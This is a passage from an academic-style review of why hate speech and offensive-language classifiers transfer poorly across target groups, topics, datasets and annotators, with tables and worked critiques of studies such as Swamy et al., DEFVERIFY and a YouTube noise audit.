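*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that two older models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, called a harmless meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". The evidence for this is the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

### New targets and new topics

If classifiers learn the words used in hate speech against particular groups, a classifier trained on hate speech against one group should miss hate speech against another. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*. They combined four datasets that record whom each hateful post attacks, and built a collection for each of ten groups, including women, Jews and Asian people. Each collection drew its hate speech equally from the four datasets, so that no one dataset's definition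 of hate would dominate. Hate speech made up 30% of every collection, so differences in prevalence cannot explain the results.

They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on all of them. The F1 score for hate was often above 0.70 when the training and test posts attacked the same group. When they attacked different groups, it was often below 0.40, which is lower than the 0.46 a program would have scored by flagging every post.

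The classifiers did better when the groups targeted in the training and test data were of a similar kind. Those trained on hate about race or religion did particularly badly on hate about gender or sexuality. Hate about race and hate about religion were closer to each other, perhaps because many hateful posts treat Muslims and Arabs as the same people. Whether the group was socially powerful mattered less. The most typical words of each collection help to explain the pattern, because learning the words typical of hate against one group does not teach a classifier those typical of another. Apart from names and slurs, these words included "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people.

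Two details of the design probably widened the gap. The harmless posts in each collection either had no recorded target or were about the same group as the hateful ones, so a mention of the group was likely to be a good sign of hate in training but not elsewhere. Yoder and colleagues also duplicated some hateful posts about groups that had too few. They describe this step before the split into training and test sets, so some copies may have ended up in both and raised the scores for matching groups. Neither detail is likely to explain a drop of more than 30 points.

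Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, found a similar drop between datasets about gender and datasets about race. They trained T5, a general-purpose language model, on datasets of hate against women and tested it on the racist and neutral tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The model's macro-F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.87 after training on datasets about race.

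Models can learn very different things even from two datasets on the same broad subject. Bourgeade and colleagues tested their models on about 6,200 posts that express hate indirectly. The model trained on Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets, which are mostly about Muslims, caught 40% of the posts attacking Muslims, 2% of those attacking Black people and 1% of those attacking immigrants. The model trained on HatEval's tweets about immigrants caught 70%, 52% and 67% of the same three groups of posts. But all the test posts were hateful, so a model that flags too much would score well, and models trained on HatEval may well flag too much.

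A study of topics found much smaller losses. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, divided equally between religion, gender, race, politics and sports. They trained BERT models on one topic, tested them on another, and calculated how much of the score they recovered:

recovery = score when trained on another topic / score when trained on the test topic

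The average was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish.

The English figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the score is F1 weighted by class size, and 66% of the English tweets are normal, 27% offensive and only 7% hateful. A program that labels every tweet normal would score about 0.52, which is 64% of the average score for training and testing on the same topic. If the F1 for hate speech fell from 0.50 to zero on a new topic and nothing else changed, recovery would still be above 95%. The Turkish result is better evidence because 28% of the tweets are hateful and 31% offensive, so a large drop in F1 on either class would have lowered the overall score a lot.

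Toraman and colleagues conclude that sports transfers worst to other topics, because models trained on it lost the most compared with their score on sports itself. But sports also had the highest same-topic score (0.85 in English), so the same score on another topic counts as a larger loss. By the recovery measure, English models trained on sports did about as well on other topics as those trained on politics (94% and 95%).

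The way researchers chose the posts probably explains why classifiers transferred well across topics here but badly across target groups in Yoder and colleagues' study. Toraman and colleagues used the same keywords to find hateful, offensive and normal tweets, so a word like "referee" or "mosque" was a weak clue to the label. The same pool of 20 annotators labelled all the topics, and the offensive class presumably contains a lot of swearing, which varies little between topics. A change of topic seems to hurt classifiers mainly when the topic was a clue to the label in training. This supports Wiegand and colleagues' account but counts against the broader claim that classifiers can't cope with new topics.

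Topic errors can also be real but make almost no difference to the overall score. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examines classifiers for TikTok comments about immigration. Comments on border control made up 1% of the test set, but their share of the false alarms was four to five times as high for classifiers trained on labels from language models, and 2.4 times as high for the classifier trained on human labels. That 1% was only about 11 comments, and leaving them out changed the macro-F1 by at most 0.004.

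### Hate without the usual words

Researchers call abuse explicit when it contains abusive words, such as "scum", and implicit when it relies on something else, such as a stereotype or sarcasm. Wiegand and colleagues give "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman" as an example of implicit abuse. None of its words is abusive, so a classifier that depends on abusive words should miss it.

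The ideal test would keep the hateful meaning and change only the wording. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) came close in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*. They had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets without the slurs and direct insults, and kept the 375 that human checkers judged to have the same meaning. On these, two older detectors, HateBERT and HateXplain, had macro-F1 scores of 0.56 and 0.55, while the researchers' own system, CADET, scored 0.76. CADET is designed to separate the writer's motive from the style and the target, and its training penalises it if its answer changes when the style does. The test excluded the 625 rewrites that failed the check, and some of those tweets may have had no hateful meaning left once the slur was gone.

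Zhao and colleagues also trained ordinary models on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate. They attribute the errors to reliance on surface cues such as slurs, but the results don't fit that explanation. A model that relied on slurs would miss most implicit hate, whereas BERT caught all of it in one dataset, with a precision of only 0.14, which suggests that it flagged nearly everything. The results of the reverse test are easier to explain. After training on implicit hate, BERT was almost always right when it flagged a post in two of the four datasets, but it missed about half of the explicit hate, so a model can apparently miss even open abuse if it has never been trained on it.

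Classifiers can also fail when familiar phrases appear in unfamiliar combinations. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) used the PLEAD dataset, in which annotators marked the part of each post that names a target, makes a threat and so on. People direct different insults at different groups, so certain targets and expressions usually appear together. To break these pairings, the researchers used language models to generate roughly 364,000 artificial posts in which every kind of target appears equally often with every kind of expression.

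Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small language model, was trained to mark threats. When trained on PLEAD, it had an F1 of 0.74 on other PLEAD posts and 0.57 on the artificial ones, although its training data contained all the threatening phrases. It marked "should be shot" as a threat in a post insulting lesbians but missed the same words in a post about what "some people believe" about Indigenous Australians. When trained on the balanced artificial posts, it scored 0.76 on those and 0.73 on the real posts in PLEAD, only 0.01 lower than when it was trained on PLEAD itself.

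The benefit was smaller on the full task of deciding whether a post is hateful and in what way. Calabrese and colleagues built a harder test from targets and expressions that were new to the artificial training data or newly combined. Models trained on PLEAD alone scored 0.46 to 0.47. Replacing three quarters of the training posts with artificial ones added about 3 points, for a best score of 0.50. Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test's labels, since an expert who checked a sample agreed with only 76% of them. Many of the posts are also odd, because a program chose the combinations without regard to whether anyone would write them, so a model could misclassify them for reasons unrelated to a learned pairing.

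*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) describes transfer between implicit hate datasets as still difficult after several years of work on methods that teach a model to group posts by their implied meaning. *Implicitly abusive language*, a position paper by Wiegand and others, attributes much of the slow progress on implicit abuse to the available datasets. It recommends dividing implicit abuse into subtypes and studying them separately.

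### Words as good evidence

One could object that a classifier should react to words, because a post full of slurs is usually offensive. The top words in Founta and colleagues' dataset were terms of abuse almost everywhere on the English-speaking internet, so a classifier that learned them should do well on other sites too.

Wiegand and colleagues' results support this. They trained the same type of classifier on each of six datasets and tested each trained classifier on all six. In the table, the explicit share is the percentage of abusive posts that contain a word from a list of abusive words. The last column shows the best score by a classifier trained on one of the other five datasets.

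| Test dataset | Explicit share | Macro-F1, trained on the same dataset | Macro-F1, best of the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) | 77% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Founta and colleagues | 76% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Razavi and colleagues | 65% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | 51% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 44% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 33% | 0.70 | 0.62 |

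The two datasets with the most explicit abuse lost only 1 to 4 points, even though one consists of Wikipedia comments and the other of tweets, and different people labelled them. Waseem and Hovy's dataset lost 16. Bourgeade and colleagues cite later studies that found the same pattern. In those studies, toxicity and offensiveness, which often depend on particular words, carried over between datasets more easily than hate speech did.

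Toraman and colleagues' tweets are a cleaner test, because the search terms used to collect them couldn't reveal the label. A simple word-count model scored 0.78 on all the English tweets together, and the best language model they tried scored 0.83.

Reliance on words is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes one when the link between word and offence came from the researchers' search terms, as with "football", or depends on who is speaking, as with reclaimed slurs. Good transfer between two datasets of explicit abuse may also overstate how well a classifier detects abuse. Wiegand and colleagues raise the possibility that these datasets contain so much explicit abuse because annotators notice it more readily. If so, annotators may have labelled implicit abuse as harmless in both datasets, and missing it would not lower a classifier's score on either.

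## The view that datasets define offence differently

When researchers test a classifier on another dataset, they score it against labels that different people assigned using a different definition of offence. A classifier that learned the first definition perfectly will still disagree with some of those labels, so a low score can be a sign of faithful learning. Yuan and Rizoiu (2025) take this view in *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning*, where they attribute poor results on new material to differences in definitions and labelling criteria.

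A classifier's score can fall sharply when only the labelling rule changes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts contain an insult, a threat or swearing, and 100 of those 300 attack a group. A classifier that flags exactly those 300 has a macro-F1 of 1 under a rule against offensive language. If the same posts are labelled under a rule against hate speech only, 200 of its flags are mistakes and its macro-F1 falls to 0.69.

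The score falls by the same amount in the other direction. A perfect hate speech classifier flags 100 of these posts, misses 200 under the broader rule, and also scores 0.69. F1 weights false flags and misses equally, so swapping the classifier's answers with the correct labels doesn't change the score. If two datasets contained the same posts and differed only in their rules, a classifier that was perfect on either one would therefore lose the same amount on the other.

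### Five written rules

The table lists the labelling rules for five widely used datasets and the labels they would give three invented tweets: (A) "That presenter is an idiot", (B) "That presenter is an idiot, like all women" and (C) "Immigrants get council flats before our own people do". These labels are based on the written rules, and annotators might have chosen differently.

| Dataset | What the positive labels cover | A | B | C |
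| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism and sexism, by eleven criteria that include slurs, negative stereotypes and unfounded criticism of a minority | Neither | Sexism | Racism |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech: hatred of a group, or language meant to insult or humiliate its members. Offensive: other offensive language | Offensive | Hate speech | Unclear |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful: nearly the same wording, plus a list of attributes such as race and religion. Abusive: offensive, abusive or aggressive language | Abusive | Hateful | Unclear |
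| OLID | Offensive: insults, threats and swearing, whether or not they have a target | Offensive | Offensive | Not offensive |
| HatEval | Hateful: disparagement of women or immigrants, including talk of immigrants as rivals for government resources | Not hateful | Hateful | Hateful |

The mild insult in A counts as offensive in three datasets and as harmless in the other two. Researchers could correct for this by moving the threshold if the rules differed only in strictness, but C shows that they also differ in the kinds of language they cover. HatEval's rule lists that kind of complaint as hate speech, while OLID's rule does not count it as offensive because it contains no insult, threat or swearing. OLID's rule is therefore broader than HatEval's for personal insults but narrower for politely worded hostility to immigrants, so no single threshold fits both.

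The rules also differ in how much they leave to the annotator's judgement. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, prefer lists of cases, such as Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria, to the looser wording of Davidson and colleagues. They object that "offensive" doesn't specify whom a post offends. But under one of Waseem and Hovy's criteria, an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic can count as offensive because of its author's screen name. A classifier given only the tweet's text cannot apply that criterion.

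Korean datasets also differ over which groups to protect. *K-HATERS* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes 192,158 comments on Korean news articles. Annotators rated how offensive each comment was towards seven kinds of target: gender, age, race or origin, religion, politics, job and disability. Any rating above zero makes the comment hate speech, even if it is only mild sarcasm or a stereotype. One example calls a journalist the Korean equivalent of "presstitute", which counts as an attack on a job. It would more naturally be a personal insult under Founta and colleagues' definition, which lists attributes such as race, religion, disability and gender.

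The choice of targets affects much of the dataset. Of the 61,444 comments that count as hate speech in K-HATERS, 34,697 (56%) have a rating above zero for politics. Some of these also attack another protected group, but a classifier that learned this rule well would still flag a great deal of political abuse as hate. Those flags would count as errors on any dataset that doesn't treat political groups as protected.

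Older Korean datasets label comments differently. BEEP! has three levels (none, offensive and hate). KoLD records whether a comment is offensive and whom it targets. K-MHaS includes profanity among its categories of hate speech, whereas K-HATERS counts swearing as merely offensive unless it accompanies an attack on a protected group. All three older datasets take at least some of their comments from the same news portal as K-HATERS, so labelling rules can differ a lot even when the language is the same and the sources overlap.

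The labelling rule and the choice of texts are hard to separate even here. Park and colleagues picked about half of the K-HATERS comments because a classifier trained on BEEP! had scored them as likely to be abusive. BEEP!'s labels therefore influenced which comments the annotators saw.

### Training and testing across four datasets

If definitions matter, classifiers should transfer well between datasets that define offence similarly and badly between datasets that define it differently. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) provide a small test of this in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They took four datasets of English tweets and reduced the labels in each to "abusive", which covered hate speech and offensive, racist and sexist tweets, or "not abusive", which included spam. They then trained a BERT model on 80% of each dataset and tested each model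 on the remaining 20% of all four. The table shows the macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on | Abusive share | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson and colleagues | Tested on Founta and colleagues | Tested on OLID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 83% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta and colleagues | 32% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
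| OLID | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Yin and Zubiaga summarise these results as drops of 2 to 30 points, but the drops run from 2 to 41 points when measured against a model trained on the test dataset. The changes range from a loss of 35 points to a gain of 14 when measured against each model's score on its own dataset. The gain belongs to the model trained on OLID, which scored 0.77 on OLID and 0.92 on Founta and colleagues' tweets. OLID is evidently a hard dataset, and a model can score higher on an easier one without being any better at detecting offence.

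The model trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset did worst on all three other datasets. The definitional explanation is that it learned to recognise racism and sexism but was tested on insults and swearing in general. In practice, almost all its offensive examples were sexist, because most of the racist tweets were no longer on Twitter when Swamy and colleagues downloaded the dataset. Only 17 were left, alongside 2,910 sexist ones.

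The results are also lopsided. Moving from Waseem and Hovy's tweets to Davidson and colleagues' gives a score of 0.53, and moving the other way gives 0.69. Swamy and colleagues conclude that training data with a larger share of abusive posts generalises better, particularly to dissimilar datasets. The accuracy figures they publish alongside the F1 scores suggest a simpler explanation for this pair. From the two figures and the share of abusive tweets, one can work out how often each model was right on each class:

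| Direction | Abusive tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy to Davidson and colleagues | about 50% | about 11% | 0.53 |
| Davidson and colleagues to Waseem and Hovy | about 50% | about 13% | 0.69 |

The two models did about equally well. Their scores differ because 83% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets are abusive. (The paper gives 77%, which leaves out the tweets labelled as hate speech.) When a model misses half of the abuse in such a collection, most of the tweets it leaves unflagged are abusive, and its F1 for the harmless class falls to about 0.41. In Waseem and Hovy's data, where 26% of tweets are abusive, the same rate of misses lowers that score much less. For this pair, the asymmetry comes almost entirely from the test sets and is little evidence of which dataset is better to train on.

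### The pairs that transfer well

The models trained on OLID and on Davidson and colleagues' tweets each lost only 2 points on Founta and colleagues' test set, and the model trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets lost 3 on OLID. Swamy and colleagues suggest that OLID and Founta and colleagues' dataset contain a lot of similar material. To check, they searched both datasets for the keywords used to collect OLID and found around 12,200 hits in OLID's 14,100 tweets, but only around 6,600 in Founta and colleagues' 100,000. An overlap of about 7% seems too low to explain losses of only 2 or 3 points, and the model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets did just as well on Founta and colleagues' test set without OLID's keywords.

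Similar rules are a better candidate explanation. All three datasets have a broad label that covers personal insults and swearing, and 85% of the abusive tweets in Founta and colleagues' dataset carry the "abusive" label rather than "hateful". But this explanation is hard to tell apart from the one about words. When a rule covers swearing, a classifier can mostly follow it by learning swear words, and Wiegand and colleagues found that Founta and colleagues' abusive tweets are unusually explicit.

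Swamy and colleagues also ran a classifier trained on OLID over all of the other three datasets and counted how many tweets with each original label it classified as offensive. These counts show more clearly than a single score where the labelling rules differ.

| Dataset | Original label | Called offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 97% |
| Founta and colleagues | Hateful | 78% |
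| Founta and colleagues | Normal | 9% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Offensive | 87% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech | 84% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Neither | 31% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 43% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Neither | 20% |

The 31% figure is the strongest evidence for the definitional view. Davidson and colleagues collected their tweets by keyword search, so even those labelled "neither" often contain profanity, as Swamy and colleagues point out. OLID's rule counts profanity as offensive, so many of these "false" flags are probably correct by the rule the classifier learned.

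The classifier caught only 43% of the sexist tweets, which is harder to explain by a difference in definitions. Some of these tweets may fall outside OLID's rule, since Waseem and Hovy also counted tweets that defend sexism without insulting anyone. But a tweet that insults women is offensive by either rule. A search of OLID for sexist terms from Hatebase found only 55 hits, and most of the dataset seems to be about politics. So the training data contained very little sexism, and a different definition would not have helped the classifier much.

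### Comparing what the labels contain

Two datasets can use the same label for quite different sets of posts. Fortuna and colleagues measured this in six English datasets. They turned each word into a list of 300 numbers that reflects how people use it, averaged these lists over each message, and then averaged the messages under each label. The distance between two labels' averages shows how much their vocabulary differs.

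Fortuna and colleagues found that hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was close to HatEval's hate speech and to "identity hate" in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, but farther from the racism and sexism in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to Jigsaw's "toxic" comments than to the misogynous tweets in the AMI dataset, although "sexist" and "misogynous" mean nearly the same thing. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that researchers define equivalent concepts in many different ways, which makes most of the public datasets incompatible.

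Differences in average word vectors don't quite establish that datasets define offence differently. These averages reflect topics and vocabulary, so they would differ between two sets of posts even if the same annotators had labelled both by the same rule. For example, Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets about football will have a different average from other sexist tweets under any definition of sexism.

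A similar doubt applies to Fortuna and colleagues' measure of how much the posts under a single label resemble one another. They found that Waseem and Hovy's "racism" label was the most uniform, and they take this as a sign that the category is well defined. But a single account wrote nearly all of those tweets, and one person repeating himself would produce equally uniform posts however vague the definition was.

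In their other experiment, they tested one classifier, Jigsaw's Perspective, on the posts under each label in turn, mixed with the harmless posts from the same dataset. Perspective scores how toxic a text is. It did well on posts labelled "toxic" or "offensive" and badly on those labelled "aggression", "racism" or "threat". On posts labelled as hate speech, its F1 was higher for Davidson and colleagues' tweets than for HatEval's.

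Differences in prevalence distort many of these comparisons, because F1 tends to be higher when more of the test posts are positive. But they can't explain the gap between those two datasets, because hate speech made up about 26% of the test posts from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and 42% of HatEval's, which should have favoured HatEval. The gap does fit the written definitions, since Perspective is meant to detect rude and disrespectful comments, and HatEval's definition of hate includes politely worded claims about immigrants and government resources.

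In a larger study, *How Well Do Hate Speech, Toxicity, Abusive and Offensive Language Classification Models...* (2021), the same three researchers mapped the labels of nine English datasets onto a common scheme, then trained BERT, ALBERT (a smaller variant of BERT) and two simpler kinds of model on them. Classifiers trained to recognise "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" posts did better on other datasets than those trained to recognise "hate speech". The definitional view predicts this, because a definition of hate speech, unlike one of rudeness, has to specify which groups it protects. The same result would also be expected if classifiers mainly learn swear words.

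The team then used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict how well a classifier would transfer to other datasets, based on the properties of 1,698 classifiers and their datasets. The most useful properties included the classifier's score on its own dataset, the labels used in training and testing, and the share of test words missing from the training data. They conclude that a classifier has to do well on its own dataset to do well on others.

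Swamy and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution about that conclusion. Of their four models, the one trained on OLID had the lowest score on its own dataset but transferred to the others about as well as any. The one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.88 on its own dataset and transferred worst. Such scores depend on how hard the dataset is as well as how good the model is, so they are probably more useful for choosing between models trained on the same dataset than for choosing between datasets.

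### Classifiers that don't follow their own rule

The definitional view assumes that a classifier learns the rule its dataset's makers wrote down. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested this assumption on six English hate speech datasets and found that it mostly did not hold.

They first broke each written definition into parts: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups such as men and white people count, and whether the definition covers slurs, stereotypes, insults to a group or incitement to violence. For each part, they recorded whether the definition included it, excluded it or didn't mention it. Davidson and colleagues' definition, for example, covers incitement to violence and insults to a group but names no particular groups.

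They then trained two BERT-style models on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a collection of 2,968 short, simple sentences written to probe hate speech classifiers. They added sentences about men and white people, along with insults and swearing that attack no group. They expected a model to get around 80% or more right on anything its dataset's definition clearly covers, because the sentences are so simple.

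Most models' predictions did not fully match their dataset's definition. Models trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset did well on incitement to violence but only moderately on expressions of hate and insults to groups, both of which the definition mentions. Those trained on HateXplain missed most of the hateful sentences, regardless of what the definition included. Models trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweet dataset did badly on race and gender, the dataset's two subjects, and labelled most of the racist sentences as sexist. Khurana and colleagues looked for a reason in the training data and found that only 64 tweets contained the word "black", 11 of which annotators had labelled as racist.

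Models trained on DynaHate followed their definition best, with one exception. DynaHate's makers told annotators that attacks on white people were out of scope, but the models flagged them anyway. In the training data, 746 of the 1,140 posts containing the word "white" are hateful, many of them because they claim that white people are superior. The models seem to have learned from such posts to associate the word "white" with hate, even in attacks that the dataset's definition excludes.

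Some of these failures may come from the test. HateCheck's sentences are written very differently from tweets, so a model could miss them yet still apply its rule to ordinary posts. Models trained on the three datasets with a separate offensive or abusive label were also at a disadvantage, because labelling a hateful sentence "offensive" was not counted as correct. When Khurana and colleagues retrained models without that label, accuracy rose for most parts of the definitions. Neither the difference in style nor the extra label explains the mistake about white people or the racist sentences labelled as sexist.

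Khurana and colleagues also tested each model on the other datasets and found no tendency for classifiers to transfer better between datasets with similar definitions. This is a direct problem for the view that differing definitions cause the drop. The models trained on DynaHate did best everywhere, catching about 90% of the hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' test set and 95% in HateXplain's, although HateXplain counts men and white people as possible targets and DynaHate does not.

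This comparison counts only how many hateful posts a model caught, so a model that flags too many posts would do well. Models trained on DynaHate may have done this, because 54% of its posts are hateful, far more than in the other datasets. A model trained on one definition can also differ from another definition mainly by flagging posts that the second allows, and this comparison doesn't count those flags. The result therefore weakens the case that differences in written definitions are the main cause of the drop, but it doesn't rule out that annotators in different datasets applied different standards.

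Classifiers learn from labels, and annotators may not follow the written definition closely or consistently. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, another of the six datasets, explicitly includes dominant groups among the possible targets of hate, but the models trained on it still failed to recognise hate against men. In the training data, Khurana and colleagues found three comments calling men trash, only one of which was labelled "hate".

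## The view that people do not agree on what is offensive

Two people can read the same definition and the same post and still disagree about whether the post is offensive. On this view, many posts, particularly about politics, have no single correct label. A classifier learns the judgements of whoever labelled its training data, and other people's labels will not necessarily match those judgements.

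Annotators often disagree even within a dataset. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, where each post is labeled hate speech, offensive or normal. Many disputes were only about severity. In the test set, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive" for 405 of the 950 disputed posts. Cross-dataset tests often merge those two labels, which would cut the disputed share of this test set from 49% to 28%.

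Disagreement among annotators can explain why a classifier scores lower on a second dataset only if the two datasets' annotators also differ as groups, for example in their politics or in how readily they call something offensive. If the same mix of people labels both datasets by the same standard, their disagreements add noise to both sets of labels and lower both scores.

### Nine classifiers and three million comments

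Much of the case for this view rests on a study of comments about American politics. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They call this a noise audit, a term from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for a check on how much decision-makers differ on the same cases. A noise audit needs no correct answers, so nobody had to label the comments.

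Eight of the nine classifiers used the same BERT model and training settings, but each was trained on a different dataset. The datasets included Davidson and colleagues' tweets, HatEval, HateXplain and OLID, and all labels were reduced to "offensive" and "not offensive". The ninth classifier was Detoxify, a public model trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected.

The classifiers agreed only a little more than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.27 for CNN, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 on nine other collections from YouTube, Twitter, Reddit and Gab.

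Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of the nine classifiers, and only 0.03% were flagged by all nine. About 17.5% were flagged by exactly one, and Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that each of these comments would have stayed up if a platform had used any of the other eight. Another 10.1% were flagged by four or five classifiers, the closest to an even split that nine allow.

Since eight of the classifiers share a design, their disagreements must come almost entirely from their training data. But the datasets differ in more than their annotators' judgements. The share of offensive posts, for example, ranges from 9% in a set of Wikipedia comments to 83% in Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and a classifier trained mostly on offensive posts will probably flag more posts of any kind.

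### What a low kappa means

Kappa corrects for the fact that two judges who answer at random will sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among larger groups. Both use the final labels, which for a classifier depend on its threshold as well as on how it ranks comments by offensiveness.

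Suppose two classifiers rank 1,000 comments in the same order, from most to least offensive, but classifier A flags the top 20% and classifier B flags the top 5%.

| | B flags | B does not flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 50 | 150 |
| A does not flag | 0 | 800 |

The two classifiers agree on 850 of the 1,000 comments, or 85%. One flags 20% of comments and the other flags 5%, so by chance both would flag 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% and both would pass 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, which makes chance agreement 77%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35, even though the classifiers always agree about which of two comments is worse. If they flagged the same share, kappa would be 1.

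The same problem affects the audit's main result. Fleiss' kappa depends on how many classifiers flagged each comment but not on which ones. We could therefore replace the nine classifiers with nine imaginary ones without changing kappa. The first would flag every comment that at least one real classifier flagged, the second every comment that at least two flagged, and so on up to the ninth, which would flag only the comments that all nine flagged. Every comment would get as many flags as before, but the imaginary classifiers would share a single ranking and differ only in their thresholds. Fleiss' kappa therefore cannot show that classifiers rank comments differently by offensiveness.

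The distribution of flags suggests that the real classifiers differed in which comments they scored as worse, as well as in their thresholds. To match that distribution, the first imaginary classifier would have to flag just over half of all comments and the ninth only three in 10,000. It is hard to believe that any of the real classifiers flagged so few comments in heated political arguments.

Kappa also falls when one answer is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 when 52 of the 53 shared answers are "yes", and 0.77 when 27 are "yes" and 26 are "no". Annotators may therefore agree on most comments and still have a low kappa if they find nearly all of the comments harmless, or nearly all of them offensive.

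### Judgements by party

To find out whether people agree any better, Weerasooriya and colleagues had Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judge 2,310 of the comments. 600 contained the word "gun", 600 contained "abortion", and the other 1,110 could be on any subject. Because 66% of the annotators in a pilot were Democrats, the final study used quotas. About twenty people judged each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the majority judgements of each group. "Classifiers" means the majority vote of the nine classifiers.

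| Groups compared | General | Abortion | Guns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Classifiers and Republicans | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Classifiers and Democrats | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Classifiers and independents | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

On general comments, each group agreed more with the other groups than with the classifiers. The sampling partly explains this. The researchers drew equal numbers of comments flagged by at most one classifier, by four or five, and by at least eight. In the middle third, a single vote decided the classifiers' majority, so that majority was unreliable. Such comments were also about three times as common in the sample as on the channels, so the table doesn't show how well people agree on ordinary comments.

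These kappas give an idea of how large a drop political disagreement could cause. If two groups flag the same share of posts, a classifier that copies one group perfectly has a macro-F1 of (1 + kappa)/2 on the other group's labels. For example, suppose Democrats and Republicans each flag 300 of 1,000 comments and have 161 of these in common, which gives a kappa of 0.34. A classifier that copies one party then has an F1 on the other party's labels of 161/300, or 0.54, for offensive comments and 561/700, or 0.80, for harmless ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.67, which is 33 points lower than on the labels of the party it copies, even though the comments and the written rule are the same. This is an extreme case, because few datasets get all their labels from one party.

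The results for abortion look like a real political divide. Independents and Republicans still agreed with each other fairly well, but neither agreed with Democrats. The results for guns are harder to interpret, because agreement between every pair of parties is close to zero. Taken literally, this means that you couldn't use Democrats' judgments of whether a comment about guns was offensive to predict Republicans' judgments, even if the comment was a plain insult. Real conflict could produce such figures, but so could careless answers or a sample in which most comments had the same label.

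The annotators also predicted how members of the other two groups would react to each comment, which the researchers call vicarious offence. On general comments, the kappa between these predictions and the groups' actual reactions was between 0.35 and 0.46, hardly better than for the annotators' own reactions. The largest improvement was in Republicans' predictions for Democrats, which had a kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.34 for Republicans' own reactions. Independents' own reactions matched Republicans' reactions better (0.39) than their predictions did (0.35).

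On abortion, independents and Republicans largely agreed about what would offend Democrats (kappa 0.57), but their predictions matched Democrats' actual reactions no better than chance (kappa 0.00 for independents and −0.05 for Republicans). High agreement between annotators can therefore come from a shared mistake, which is a problem for any dataset whose makers ask annotators to judge what other people would find offensive.

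Republicans and Democrats differ partly over style. Republicans marked 94% of the general comments containing "fuck" as offensive, and Democrats marked 88%. Democrats, but not Republicans, objected to a comment that contained no swearing but called reports about covid deaths fear-mongering. People who find a comment offensive usually don't want it removed. Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23% of the general comments they had marked as offensive, and independents wanted to remove 17%.

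### How much politics matters

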